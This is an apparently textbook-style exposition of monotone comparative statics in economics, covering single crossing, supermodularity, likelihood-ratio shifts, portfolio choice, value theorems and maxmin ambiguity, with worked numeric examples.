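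Athey proved in 2002 that a stronger shift in beliefs, one in the monotone likelihood ratio order, is enough. This order requires that the ratio of the new probability to the old one never fall from one state to the next. In the table, the ratio falls from 1 in state 1 to 0 in state 2, so the shift does not qualify. A move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) would, because its ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4.

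The theorem is that if u satisfies single crossing in (x;s) and beliefs rise in the monotone likelihood ratio order, V satisfies single crossing in (x;t). Here is the main case of Sarver's proof, with every state having positive probability at every t. Single crossing means there is a state s₀ such that g is zero or negative below it and zero or positive above it, unless g has the same strict sign everywhere, in which case the result is immediate. Let r(s) = π_t′(s)/π_t(s) be the likelihood ratio. Then in every state

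g(s)π_t′(s) ≥ r(s₀)g(s)π_t(s).

Above s₀, the gain is not negative and its probability has been multiplied by at least r(s₀). Below s₀, the gain is not positive and its probability has been multiplied by at most r(s₀). At s₀ the two sides are equal. Adding over the states gives

expected gain at t′ ≥ r(s₀) × expected gain at t.

Since r(s₀) is positive, an expected gain that is zero or positive at t cannot become negative at t′, and one that is positive at t stays positive. The gain may still shrink, because r(s₀) can be below 1.

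The proof requires a weaker condition than single crossing in each state. The gain may fall from positive to zero as the state rises, as long as it does not become negative. Such a tie would violate the strict half of single crossing if the state were known, but the result for the expected gain still holds when every state has positive probability.

Quah and Strulovici's 2010 paper derives Athey's result from the aggregation theorem. For each state, treat g(s)π_t(s) as a function of t. Its sign never changes with t, so it satisfies single crossing. If a lower state s₁ has a negative gain and a higher state s₂ has a positive one, the ratio of loss to gain is

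−g(s₁)π_t(s₁) / [g(s₂)π_t(s₂)].

A likelihood-ratio shift makes s₁ less likely relative to s₂, so this ratio never rises and signed-ratio monotonicity holds.

The same calculation shows why no weaker shift works for every single-crossing payoff. If s₁ becomes more likely relative to s₂, we can choose a loss in s₁ and a gain in s₂ that make the higher action worthwhile before the shift but not after it. We can set the gains in the other states so close to zero that they don't affect the result, with signs that preserve single crossing.

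The two benchmark results therefore pair the conditions in opposite ways:

| Payoff in each state | Shift in beliefs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Supermodular in (x,s) | First-order stochastic dominance | Supermodular in (x,t) |
| Single crossing in (x;s) | Monotone likelihood ratio | Single crossing in (x;t) |

The weaker condition on payoffs requires the stronger shift in beliefs. With two states, the two shifts coincide, since each means the higher state becomes more likely. With more states they can differ, but many standard families satisfy both. Sarver lists the normal distribution with a rising mean and fixed variance, and the exponential and Poisson distributions with rising means. The likelihood-ratio condition fails, for example, when a variable is either zero or a positive number, with fixed probabilities, and the positive number rises with t. This resembles the shift from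 state 2 to state 3 above.

When the action has several components, V must also be quasisupermodular in the action. The likelihood-ratio condition does not ensure this, because an average of quasisupermodular functions may not be quasisupermodular, even when beliefs are fixed. Sarver's version of the theorem therefore assumes that u is supermodular in the components of the action, but assumes only single crossing between the action and the state.

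### States and signals with more than one dimension

Athey's single-crossing result also relies on the state being a single number. Suppose a bakery's sales depend on the weather, which can be cold or warm, and on whether there is a festival. The gains from a larger batch are:

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| No festival | −1 | −3 |
| Festival | 2 | 1 |

Warm ranks above cold, and a festival ranks above no festival. No move to a higher state turns a positive gain into a negative one, so single crossing holds. If a festival has a probability of one half whatever the weather, and a forecast raises the probability of warm weather from 0.1 to 0.9, the weather improves in the likelihood-ratio order, but the expected gain falls from 0.35 to −0.85. The table is the earlier two-state counterexample with the weather in place of t.

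Quah and Strulovici give conditions that restore the result, including signed-ratio monotonicity across suitably ordered states. Another solution, also due to Athey, is to require the payoff to be log-supermodular. For a positive payoff, this means that its logarithm is supermodular. If both the payoff and the probabilities are log-supermodular, so is expected utility, even when the state has several components.

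Information from several sources raises a related difficulty. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) shows that the likelihood-ratio order can rank the signals from each of two sources but not the signals from both together. For example, a low report from one survey might lead to beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three states, and a low report from another to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The second beliefs first-order stochastically dominate the first, but the likelihood ratio of the second to the first falls from 1 to 0.67 before rising to 1.5. A firm with a single-crossing payoff might therefore choose a lower action after the second report.

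Another way to avoid restrictions on beliefs is to restrict utility much more severely. Kartik and colleagues ask when the difference in expected utility between any two lotteries changes sign at most once as t rises. They find that utility from an outcome a must take the form

g₁(a)f₁(t) + g₂(a)f₂(t) + c(t),

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once and their relative importance moves in one direction as t rises. So people with different t can disagree about outcomes only through the weights they put on two common functions, g₁ and g₂.

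A voter with ideal policy t who loses (a − t)² from policy a has utility of this form, since −(a − t)² = 2ta − a² − t². The difference in expected utility between two lotteries is then linear in t. The result fails if the loss is the distance |a − t|. For example, voters whose ideal policies lie strictly between −1 and 1 prefer policy 0 for certain to an equal chance of −1 or 1, while all others are indifferent, so the difference goes from zero to positive and back to zero as t increases. Kartik and colleagues show that the square is the only power of the distance for which the result holds.

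*Strictly Speaking* (2026) considers the opposite problem of fixing a single-crossing payoff and characterising the families of weights that preserve single crossing. Athey's theorem is of this kind, since it allows any single-crossing payoff and restricts how the probabilities can change.

### How much to invest in a risky asset

Portfolio choice illustrates the trade-off between the two benchmark results. Suppose an investor has wealth m and puts x into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. Each unit in the risky asset becomes s units, and each unit in the safe asset becomes r. Final wealth is

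W = xs + (m − x)r = mr + x(s − r),

and the investor maximises the expected value of u(W).

For every strictly increasing u, the payoff satisfies single crossing in (x;s). Raising the investment from x to x′ changes final wealth by (x′ − x)(s − r), so wealth and utility both fall if the risky asset returns less than the safe one, stay the same if the returns are equal and rise if the risky asset returns more. By Athey's theorem, a likelihood-ratio improvement in the return raises the best investment or leaves it unchanged, whether the investor is risk-averse, risk-loving or a mixture of the two.

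First-order dominance does not guarantee this. In a slight variant of an example by Sarver, the investor has 80 and the safe asset returns 1 per unit invested. The investor values each unit of wealth at 1 up to 100 and at 0.1 beyond that. The risky asset becomes worthless with probability 0.4 and doubles in value with probability 0.6. The best choice is to put 20 in the risky asset, which brings wealth to exactly 100 if the asset succeeds.

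Now suppose success triples the investment instead of doubling it. An investment of 10 is enough to reach 100, and the best investment falls from 20 to 10. The gains from investing 20 instead of 10 are −10 if the asset becomes worthless, 10 if it doubles and 2 if it triples, the same pattern as −1, 4 and 1 in the three-state example. The expected gain falls from 2 to −2.8.

To find when dominance is enough, we need to know when the payoff is supermodular. If u is twice differentiable, the slope of the payoff in x is u′(W)(s − r). The rate at which this slope changes with s is

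u′(W) + x(s − r)u″(W).

Let A(W) = −u″(W)/u′(W) be absolute risk aversion. Since x(s − r) = W − mr, the expression equals

u′(W)[1 − A(W)W + A(W)mr].

The term A(W)W is relative risk aversion, which measures reluctance to gamble a fixed proportion of wealth. If the investor is risk-averse, A(W)mr is at least zero, and so is the whole expression whenever relative risk aversion is at most 1. The payoff is then supermodular, and any improvement in the return by first-order dominance raises the best investment or leaves it unchanged. Sarver calls the restrictions on utility needed for such results fairly strong.

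A limit of 1 is sufficient but not always necessary. If relative risk aversion is a constant ρ above 1, the expression is nonnegative as long as

W ≤ mr·ρ/(ρ − 1).

With ρ = 3, for instance, final wealth must be no more than 1.5 times what the safe asset alone would provide. Supermodularity can therefore hold over a limited range of returns and investments even for quite cautious investors.

The next table compares two investors with constant relative risk aversion. The safe asset returns 1, and the risky asset becomes worthless with probability 0.4. As its return in the event of success rises, the best share of wealth to invest is:

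| Return if the asset succeeds | Relative risk aversion 1 | Relative risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 9 | 55.0% | 12.5% |

Each row dominates the one above it. The less cautious investor invests more with each step down the table. The more cautious investor also invests more at first, but invests less when the return rises from 5 to 9, because a smaller investment now provides plenty of wealth in the good state and loses less in the bad one.

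The mathematics behind Athey's theorem can also compare investors who face the same risky asset. Suppose two risk-averse investors have the same wealth and beliefs, and Bob has higher absolute risk aversion than Ann at every level of wealth. At an investment x, the expected gain from investing slightly more is

Σ π(s)(s − r)u′(W).

The factor π(s)(s − r) changes sign once, from negative to positive, so we can treat it as the gain and marginal utility u′(W) as the weight. When x is positive, wealth rises with s, and the ratio of Ann's marginal utility to Bob's rises with wealth because she is less risk-averse. The earlier proof then applies with these weights in place of probabilities. Ann would benefit from investing slightly more whenever Bob would, so her best investment is at least as large as his.

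Sarver points out that the comparison reverses if Bob's best choice is to sell the asset short (a negative x). Ann then takes a short position at least as large as his, because a larger short position also means more risk.

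## How to test for supermodularity and single crossing

In the portfolio problem, we differentiated the payoff once in the investment and once in the return to find where it was supermodular. The same calculation works for any smooth objective, and a version of it works for a table of numbers. An objective that fails the test may still pass after a change of scale or on a smaller set of actions.

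### Using derivatives

Suppose x and t are numbers drawn from intervals and V is twice continuously differentiable. V is then supermodular in (x,t) if and only if V_xt is at least zero everywhere, because

V(x′,t′) − V(x,t′) − V(x′,t) + V(x,t) = ∬ V_xt,

where the integral runs over the rectangle between the two actions and the two parameters. If V_xt is never negative, neither is the integral. If V_xt is negative at some point, it is also negative on a small rectangle around that point, and the four-number inequality fails there.

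If V is differentiable in only one of the two variables, we can use the earlier tests that need one derivative, which check either that V_x never falls as t rises or that V_t never falls as x rises.

When the action has several components, Topkis's theorem requires a nonnegative cross-derivative for each pair of action components and for each pair of an action component and a parameter. With three action components and two parameters, there are nine derivatives to check. Second derivatives in a single component, such as V_xx, do not matter, and neither does the cross-derivative between the two parameters.

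The term f(x + y) is supermodular if f is convex, because its cross-derivative is f″(x + y). Similarly, f(x − y) is supermodular if f is concave. The term −(x + y)² in Sarver's counterexample is not supermodular because it is concave in x + y. In a variant, Sarver replaces the square with a power between 0 and 1, which gives terms such as −√(x + y). These are convex in x + y, so x and y become complements and both rise with t.

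Single crossing has no equally simple test. It concerns the sign of V(x′,t) − V(x,t), which is the integral of V_x from x to x′. Even if V_x changes sign in the right direction at every x, the integral may not. A sufficient condition is that, for any t′ > t, there is a positive number k such that

V_x(x,t′) ≥ k·V_x(x,t) for every x.

Integrating both sides shows that the gain from a higher action at t′ is at least k times the gain at t, so the gain cannot change from positive to negative as the parameter moves from t to t′. Here k may depend on t and t′ but not on x. Quah and Strulovici's condition for interval dominance is weaker because it lets k rise with x.

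### Using a grid

Suppose a table gives V for 10 actions and 10 parameter values. Supermodularity requires an inequality to hold for every pair of actions and every pair of parameter values, which makes 45 × 45 = 2,025 inequalities. Checking the 81 that involve neighbouring actions and neighbouring parameter values is enough.

To prove this, take two neighbouring actions and write g(t) for the gain from the higher one. If g does not fall between any two neighbouring values of t, it does not fall over a longer range, because

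g(t₃) − g(t₁) = [g(t₃) − g(t₂)] + [g(t₂) − g(t₁)].

The gain from a move of several steps is the sum of the gains from the single steps, so if none of those gains falls as t rises, their sum doesn't fall either.

For single crossing, we can still restrict attention to neighbouring values of t. If the sign of a gain never falls from one value to the next, it never falls at all. But we can't restrict attention to neighbouring actions. The three-action example that introduced interval dominance had these gains:

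| | From action 1 to 2 | From action 2 to 3 | From action 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low t | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| High t | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Both neighbouring pairs of actions pass the single-crossing test, but the pair of actions 1 and 3 fails. The last column is the sum of the other two, and adding gains can break single crossing. A 10 × 10 table therefore needs a check of all 45 pairs of actions at each of the 9 steps in t, or 405 checks. Testing the neighbouring gains for signed-ratio monotonicity would also be sufficient, but it takes just as many checks, because each step needs one for each of the 9 neighbouring gains and one for each of the 36 pairs of those gains.

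The difference in the number of checks grows with the number of components. If an action has three components with ten levels each, testing supermodularity among them cell by cell takes 2,430 checks, while applying the definition directly means checking nearly half a million pairs of points. This shortcut doesn't work for quasisupermodularity.

A grid test of a continuous objective covers only the points on the grid. For a smooth objective, the test checks only the sign of the average of V_xt over each cell, so V_xt could be negative in part of a cell that passes.

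### Changing the scale

If V fails, we can look for a strictly increasing rescaling that passes. For a positive objective, the first one to try is the logarithm. In terms of V itself, log-supermodularity requires

V(x′,t′)·V(x,t) ≥ V(x′,t)·V(x,t′),

which is the four-number inequality with products in place of sums. For a smooth V, the test is V·V_xt ≥ V_x·V_t. Products of log-supermodular functions always pass, because their logarithms add. Sums may not. The functions x and t are both log-supermodular for positive x and t, but x + t is not. When each variable rises from 1 to 2, the left side is 4 × 2 = 8 and the right side is 3 × 3 = 9.

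In Sarver's pricing example, we took the logarithm of profit to show that the best price never rises as demand becomes more elastic. The argument also works for other demand functions, because the derivative of log demand with respect to price is −E/p, where E is the elasticity of demand. Any change that raises the elasticity at every price therefore lowers the best price or leaves it unchanged.

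The rescaling may also depend on t, as when we divided the monopolist's profit, NqP(q) − C(Nq), by the number of customers N. Before the division, the cross-derivative in q and N is

P(q) + qP′(q) − C′(Nq) − NqC″(Nq).

With P(q) = 10 − q and a constant cost of 2 per unit, the cross-derivative of total profit is 8 − 2q, which is negative when q is above 4. But profit per customer is (8 − q)q, which doesn't depend on N, so the best q is 4 in every market. In general, the cross-derivative of profit per customer is −qC″(Nq), so if C is convex, the best q falls or stays the same as the market grows, the reverse of the earlier result for a concave C.

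Dividing the objective by a function of x can change which action is best, so it is not just a rescaling. Suppose a firm can sell one unit at a price of 10 or two units at a price of 6 each, and each unit costs t. Profit per unit is 10 − t if it sells one and 6 − t if it sells two. Moving from one unit to two changes profit per unit by −4 at every t, so profit per unit has increasing differences, and Topkis's theorem correctly implies that the output with the highest profit per unit never falls as t rises. That output is always one unit. Total profit, however, is 9 from one unit and 10 from two when t is 1, and 7 from one and 6 from two when t is 3, so the output that maximises total profit falls from two units to one.

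### Which failures a change of scale can repair

For a smooth objective V and a smooth increasing function g, the cross-derivative of g(V) is

g′(V)·V_xt + g″(V)·V_x·V_t.

If V is strictly increasing in both x and t, the second term is positive for a convex g and can outweigh a negative V_xt. Li Calzi (1990), in *Generalized symmetric supermodular functions*, used this formula to show that a suitable g exists whenever V is smooth and has strictly positive slopes in all its arguments on a closed and bounded box. Taking g(V) = e^(kV) works if k is large enough. Li Calzi's example is x/y, for x no greater than −1 and y between 1/2 and 1. Its cross-derivative, −1/y², is negative everywhere, but e^(4x/y) is supermodular.

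This result is of limited use for a firm's profit, because if V always rises with x, the best x is the highest one available. The result matters more for utility and production functions, where a budget or a cost limits the choice. However, we can't rescale a production function and then subtract the original cost.

Without strictly positive slopes, a suitable rescaling may not exist, even if V satisfies single crossing in both directions. Li Calzi gives an example due to Shannon:

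| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low t | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High t | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose a rescaling turns payoffs 1 and 2 into p and q at the low t, and payoffs 3, 4 and 5 into a, b and c at the high t. Increasing differences requires b − a ≥ q − p between actions 1 and 2, and c − a ≤ q − p between actions 3 and 4. Together these imply c ≤ b, which is impossible because the rescaling must preserve the order of payoffs 4 and 5. The argument holds even if the two rows use different rescalings. The set of best actions does rise, from {2, 3} to {3}, but only the ordinal theory covers this case. So if every rescaling we try fails, we still have to check single crossing directly.

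### Restricting the actions

Before testing, we can drop any action that could never be best, since it doesn't affect the choice. In the pricing example, the logarithm of profit exists only for prices above the unit cost. Sarver points out that we can ignore the other prices because the firm would never choose them. In the growing market example, if we know that no q above 4 can be best, we only need to test the cross-derivative 8 − 2q for q up to 4, where it is never negative.

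The remaining actions must still form a lattice, and the theorem is easiest to apply if we keep the same ones at every t. If they vary with t, they must rise in the strong set order. Without this requirement, we could keep only the best action at each t, and any objective would appear to pass because there would be no payoffs to compare.

A change of variables can also simplify the set of actions. Sarver considers someone with wealth w who consumes c₁ now and saves the rest at a gross return R, so that later consumption is c₂ = R(w − c₁). The affordable pairs (c₁,c₂) form a triangle, which is not a lattice. But if we substitute for c₂, the person chooses a single number between 0 and w to maximise

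u(c₁) + βu(R(w − c₁)),

where β is the positive weight on later utility. The cross-derivative in c₁ and w is −βR²u″, which is at least zero if u is concave. The range of c₁ also rises with w in the strong set order, so a richer person consumes at least as much now. Substituting for c₁ instead gives the same result for later consumption.

### Building an objective from simpler parts

Sums of supermodular functions with nonnegative weights are supermodular. Limits of supermodular functions are also supermodular, because weak inequalities still hold in the limit. Single crossing, however, can fail in the limit. Suppose the gain from a higher action is 1 at a low t and 1/n at a high t. Single crossing holds for every n, but in the limit the gain falls from 1 to 0, which violates the requirement that a strictly positive gain remain strictly positive as t rises.

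We can also maximise out a variable. Suppose the objective f depends on x, t and a further choice y, such as the number of staff a baker hires after deciding how much to bake. Let v(x,t) be the highest value of f over y. If f is supermodular in x, t and y jointly, then v is supermodular in (x,t) (Topkis's value theorem).

For the proof, take two points a and b, each consisting of an action and a parameter. Let y_a be best at a and y_b best at b. Then

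v(a) + v(b) = f(a,y_a) + f(b,y_b)

≤ f(a∧b, y_a∧y_b) + f(a∨b, y_a∨y_b), because f is supermodular,

≤ v(a∧b) + v(a∨b), because v is the highest value at each point.

If the available values of y depend on the other variables, the available combinations must form a lattice, because the proof uses their meets and joins.

Maximising out can also reduce several choices to one. Suppose the monopolist chooses both N and q and pays K(N,t) to reach N customers, where a higher t lowers the cost of reaching additional ones. Sarver first maximises out q, which leaves a function of N minus K(N,t). The resulting objective has increasing differences in N and t for any demand curve and any production cost, so the best N rises or stays the same as t rises. The best q then moves in the same direction as N if the production cost is concave, and in the opposite direction if it is convex.

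Dynamic programming combines all these rules. Suppose someone starts each period with last period's action x and the current state s, and then chooses a new action y. The highest total payoff obtainable from (x,s) satisfies

v(x,s) = max over y of {u(x,s,y) + β × expected v(y,s′)},

where s′ is the next state and β is a discount factor below 1. Hopenhayn and Prescott applied the value theorem to this problem in 1992. Start with v equal to zero, and calculate the right-hand side repeatedly, using each result as the next v. If u is jointly supermodular and a higher s makes higher next states more likely in the sense of first-order dominance, each round adds, averages and maximises supermodular functions. Under standard continuity and boundedness conditions, the results converge to the true v, which is therefore supermodular too. If the same actions are always available, the best y rises or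 stays the same as x and s rise.

### An ordinal version of the value theorem

Dziewulski and Quah (2016), in *Supermodular value functions and supermodular correspondences*, weakened the theorem's condition on y, the variable that is maximised out. Here y is a single number and z stands for the remaining variables. Suppose the same values of y are available at every z, and the possible z form a convex lattice (one with no gaps). Then v(z) is still supermodular if f is continuous and supermodular in z at each y and satisfies single crossing in (y;z).

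They apply this to a firm that can switch between technologies. Suppose k units of capital and l units of labour produce √(kl) with one technology and kl/4 with another. With one unit of capital, the second technology's output advantage is −0.75 with 1 unit of labour, −1 with 4, zero with 16 and 3 with 36. The advantage falls before it rises, so output is not jointly supermodular in the inputs and the technology, and Topkis's version does not apply. But for positive amounts of the inputs, the advantage changes sign only once, from negative to positive, so the output from the better technology is supermodular in capital and labour. If labour becomes cheaper, a firm with limits on both inputs uses at least as much of each as before, and may move to the second technology.

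The condition that y be freely available is essential. Dziewulski and Quah give a counterexample, which we can turn into a story about a baker's oven. The old oven earns 0.5 if the baker makes neither bread nor cakes (by renting it out, say), 1 with either one and 1.5 with both. The new oven earns 2 whatever the baker makes. Now suppose the baker must use the new oven when making cakes and the old one otherwise:

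| | No cakes | Cakes |
|---|---|---|
| No bread | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bread | 1 | 2 |

Payoffs with each oven are supermodular, and the new oven is always better, so single crossing holds. But adding bread gains 0.5 without cakes and nothing with them. Topkis's theorem allows restrictions of this kind, but it requires joint supermodularity, which fails here because the new oven's advantage shrinks as the baker makes more.

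Quasisupermodularity also survives maximising out, as Li Calzi showed in 1990. Suppose f is quasisupermodular in all its variables and v(a) ≥ v(a∧b). With y_a and y_b as before,

f(a,y_a) = v(a) ≥ v(a∧b) ≥ f(a∧b, y_a∧y_b).

Quasisupermodularity then gives f(a∨b, y_a∨y_b) ≥ f(b,y_b) = v(b), so v(a∨b) ≥ v(b). The same argument works for strict inequalities. Taking a maximum can therefore preserve an ordinal condition, even though taking a sum may not.

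### Why minimising is different

Suppose a baker's shop earns x + t, but the landlord can pay the baker a fixed 1 instead and keep the earnings. Let y = 1 if the baker keeps the earnings and y = 0 if the baker gets the fixed payment. The baker's income is

f = y(x + t) + (1 − y),

which is jointly supermodular, since each cross-derivative is 0 or 1. If the landlord always picks the option that leaves the baker less, the baker gets the smaller of 1 and x + t. When x and t can each be 0 or 1, a higher x adds 1 at the low t and nothing at the high t, so supermodularity fails. If the baker picked the better option, a higher x would add nothing at the low t and 1 at the high t.

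The proof of the value theorem does not work for a minimum. A proof for that case would have to take the values of y that minimize the payoff at the meet and at the join, and show that the two resulting payoffs add up to at least v(a) + v(b). In the example, the landlord chooses y = 1 at the meet and y = 0 at the join. Joint supermodularity gives an upper bound on the sum of those two payoffs, but the proof needs a lower bound. This matters for anyone who values an action by its lowest expected payoff over several possible beliefs.

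Dziewulski and Quah give a different condition for minimisation, which they call lower supermodularity. For any outcome available at the meet of a and b and any outcome available at their join, there must be an outcome available at a and another at b whose sum is no larger than the sum of the first two. They use it to study a firm's cost function, the lowest cost of producing each output at given input prices. If cost is supermodular in output and the price of one input, the firm produces at least as much when that input becomes cheaper. Their conditions for cost to be supermodular in this way are that output is continuous, strictly increasing and supermodular in the inputs, and concave in the other inputs when the amount of that input is fixed.

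### What preferences reveal

The tests so far assume that we know V. If we only observe choices, we learn which options someone prefers but not by how much. In *Supermodularity and preferences*, Chambers and Echenique (2009) studied preferences over a finite lattice under which a higher option is never worse. They showed that such preferences have a supermodular utility function if and only if they are quasisupermodular, so for these preferences supermodularity adds no testable restriction beyond quasisupermodularity.

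If higher options are always strictly better, quasisupermodularity holds automatically, so a supermodular utility function exists. One such function gives the worst options a utility of 1, the next worst 2, then 4, 8 and so on. The join of any two unordered options is strictly better than both, so its utility is at least twice that of the better one, and therefore at least the sum of the two options' utilities.

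In *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, an earlier version of the paper, Chambers and Echenique (2006) conclude that supermodularity is a doubtful definition of complementary goods, because it follows merely from a preference for more. Ties can still refute supermodularity, since someone who likes bread or cake but gains nothing from having both would violate quasisupermodularity. When more is sometimes better and sometimes worse, as in Shannon's example, preferences can be quasisupermodular without having any supermodular utility function.

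Chambers and Echenique extend the result to a consumer who buys different bundles at different prices. Under their assumptions, which include consistent choices and a finite lattice of possible bundles, any purchases that some utility function can explain have a supermodular explanation too. Afriat had proved a similar result for concave utility in 1967. But requiring both properties at once can be refuted, as these purchases show:

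| Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Bundle bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | (1,2) | 4.2 |
| 2.1 | 1 | (2,1) | 5.2 |

The consumer spends more and good 2 has become cheaper, yet the consumer buys less of it. Suppose a utility function u were both concave and supermodular. Then

u(1.5,2) − u(2,2) ≥ u(1,2) − u(1.5,2), by concavity, and

u(2,2) − u(2,1) ≥ u(1.5,2) − u(1.5,1), by supermodularity.

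Adding these gives u(1.5,2) − u(2,1) ≥ u(1,2) − u(1.5,1). At the first prices, the consumer could have bought (1.5,1) for 4.1, so the right-hand side is positive. At the second prices, the consumer could have bought (1.5,2) for 5.15, so the left-hand side is negative, which contradicts the inequality.

Supermodularity rules out more behaviour when the sizes of payoffs matter as well as their order. Chambers and Echenique give the example of Becker's model of marriage, in which couples produce a surplus and the best matching maximises the total. Suppose two tall people produce 3, a tall and a short person produce 2, and two short people produce nothing. Two mixed couples then produce 4, while matching like with like produces 3. Changing the three amounts to 4, 2 and 1 would keep their order and make the surplus supermodular, but matching like with like would become best. Firms' choices at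 different input prices also reveal sizes, because the price at which a larger input stops being worthwhile measures how much revenue the extra input adds.

### A test using the frequency of choices

In *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, Bhatt (2025) asks whether an analyst can test single crossing without knowing the decision maker's utility or information. The decision maker has prior beliefs about the state, sees a private signal, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The analyst knows the prior and observes how often each action occurs in each state. The states and the actions each form a finite, ranked list, and there are at least as many actions as states.

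Suppose the decision maker has a single-crossing utility function, and the signals satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio condition, so that higher signals are relatively more likely in higher states. Bhatt proves that such a model can explain the data if and only if the action frequencies satisfy the same condition, which means that for any two actions, the ratio of the higher action's frequency to the lower action's frequency rises with the state.

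This is stricter than requiring higher actions to be more common in higher states. Suppose a baker chooses among three batch sizes with these frequencies:

| | 40 loaves | 60 loaves | 80 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary day | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Busy day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Batches of at least 60 become more common as the town gets busier, and so do batches of 80. But the ratio of 60-loaf to 40-loaf batches falls from 0.5 to 0.2 before rising to 1, so the data fail the test. The data would pass if the frequencies on ordinary days were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

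The condition is necessary because, by Athey's theorem, higher signals lead to higher actions. To prove that it is also sufficient, Bhatt has to find a suitable model for any data that satisfy it. Bhatt treats each action as if it were the signal that led to it, which gives beliefs ordered by likelihood ratio. Constructing the utility function is harder. Bhatt builds it from the gains between neighbouring actions and imposes signed-ratio conditions on those gains, because single crossing for neighbours does not guarantee single crossing for distant pairs.

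If the data fail the test, the baker's utility may violate single crossing, or the baker's information may not be ordered in the required way, and the test does not show which. Passing does not generally prove that utility satisfies single crossing, since another model might also fit the data. With two states and two actions, however, Bhatt shows that only a single-crossing utility function can explain data that pass. A baker who preferred large batches on quiet days and small ones on busy days would bake large batches more often on quiet days, whatever the signals.

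Bhatt also considers testing single crossing without any assumption about the signals. For any two actions that both occur in the data, the higher action's average gain over the lower one must be at least zero in the states where the decision maker chose the higher action, and at most zero in the states where the decision maker chose the lower one. With two actions, single crossing rules out data in which the higher action becomes relatively less common at every higher state, unless the decision maker is always indifferent. Bhatt expects the restrictions from single crossing alone to be weak, and does not apply either test to actual choices.

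## Worst-case objectives with several possible beliefs

A baker in a new town may be unable to say whether the chance of a busy day is 30 per cent or 90 per cent. Economists speak of ambiguity when someone regards several probability distributions as possible. Under maxmin expected utility, the baker values each action by its lowest expected payoff over those distributions and chooses the action with the highest value. If Π(t) is the set of beliefs at parameter t, the objective is

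V(x,t) = min over π in Π(t) of Σ π(s)u(x,s).

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived this rule from axioms about preferences. The new axiom weakens one from expected utility. It requires that someone who prefers plan f to plan g still prefer f after both are mixed in the same proportion with a sure outcome. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third plan, and so rules out a taste for hedging.

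The set of beliefs is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. This assumption loses no generality, because adding mixtures doesn't change the worst case. For example, someone with only two forecasts values each action at the lower of its two expected payoffs, and no mixture of the forecasts gives a lower one.

Because V is a minimum, it may not be supermodular even when the functions it is taken over are. The same happened to the baker's income in the earlier example, where the landlord chose the option that left the baker less.

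### When each action has its own worst case

Suppose a café must sell either soup or ice cream tomorrow. Soup, the lower action, earns 1 if the day is cold and nothing if it is warm. Ice cream, the higher action, earns 1 if the day is warm and nothing if it is cold. The gain from ice cream rises from −1 in the cold state to 1 in the warm state, so the payoff is supermodular, and an owner with a single belief would lean towards ice cream as warm weather became more likely. An owner who uses the maxmin rule may not:

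| Probability of warm weather | Worst case for soup | Worst case for ice cream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Ice cream |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Soup |
| 0.4 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.4 | Ice cream |

The lowest probability of warm weather rises from the first row to the second, yet the owner switches to soup. The owner evaluates ice cream using the lowest probability of warm weather, a, and soup using the highest, b. Ice cream is therefore worth a and soup 1 − b, so the gain from choosing ice cream is a + b − 1. In the second row, a is 0.1 higher than in the first but b is 0.4 lower, so the gain falls by 0.3. In the third row, both a and b are higher than in the first, and the owner sells ice cream again.

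With two states, V is supermodular for every supermodular payoff only if neither end of the range falls. If a falls, ice cream loses value relative to a lower action with a sure payoff. If b falls, soup gains value relative to a higher action with a sure payoff.

The difficulty disappears if one belief is the worst for every action. The baker who sells loaves for 3 never earns less when more visitors come, so the lowest probability of a busy day is the worst case for every batch. Suppose there will be 45 or 70 visitors. If the probability of 70 was between 0.3 and 0.9 and is now between 0.4 and 0.5, the baker's choice rises from 45 loaves to 70, just as it did when a single probability rose from 0.3 to 0.4.

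Ui (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, studies investors who receive private signals of unknown accuracy and whose payoffs depend on what other investors do. They behave as if they used different beliefs to evaluate different actions. A safe action, meaning one with a constant payoff, is worth the same under every belief, so widening the set of beliefs can only lower the worst-case value of the alternative. The safe action for a speculator is to refrain from attacking a currency, and for a creditor it is to refuse to renew a loan. Ui finds that when the quality of signals is more ambiguous, a currency crisis is less likely and a debt crisis is more likely.

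### Why higher values do not imply higher actions

One way for a set of beliefs to rise is for every new belief to first-order stochastically dominate some old one. For closed, bounded and convex sets, Dziewulski and Quah (2024, *Supplement to “Comparative Statics with Linear Objectives”*) prove that this happens exactly when the worst-case expected value does not fall for any payoff that increases with the state. Dominance immediately implies that the worst case does not fall, because the expected payoff under any new belief is at least that under an old belief it dominates, and so at least the old minimum.

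The café's move from the first row to the second satisfies this condition, because every probability between 0.4 and 0.5 is above 0.3. So the condition that raises the value of increasing payoffs does not ensure a higher choice. Soup's payoff falls with the state, but that is not essential to the failure. In an example from the supplement, both payoffs increase with the state:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
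|---|---|---|---|
| Low action | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| High action | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Gain from the high action | −5 | 3 | 3 |

The old set contains beliefs A and B and all their mixtures. The new set contains only belief C, which dominates A.

| Belief | Probabilities | Expected payoff, low action | Expected payoff, high action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 9 | 8 |
| B (old) | 0.25, 0.625, 0.125 | 7 | 8 |
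| C (new) | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 13 | 12 |

Once belief B is no longer possible, the worst-case value of the low action rises from 7 to 13 and that of the high action rises from 8 to 12, so the choice falls from high to low. The low action gains more because it earns most of its payoff in state 3, which B makes unlikely.

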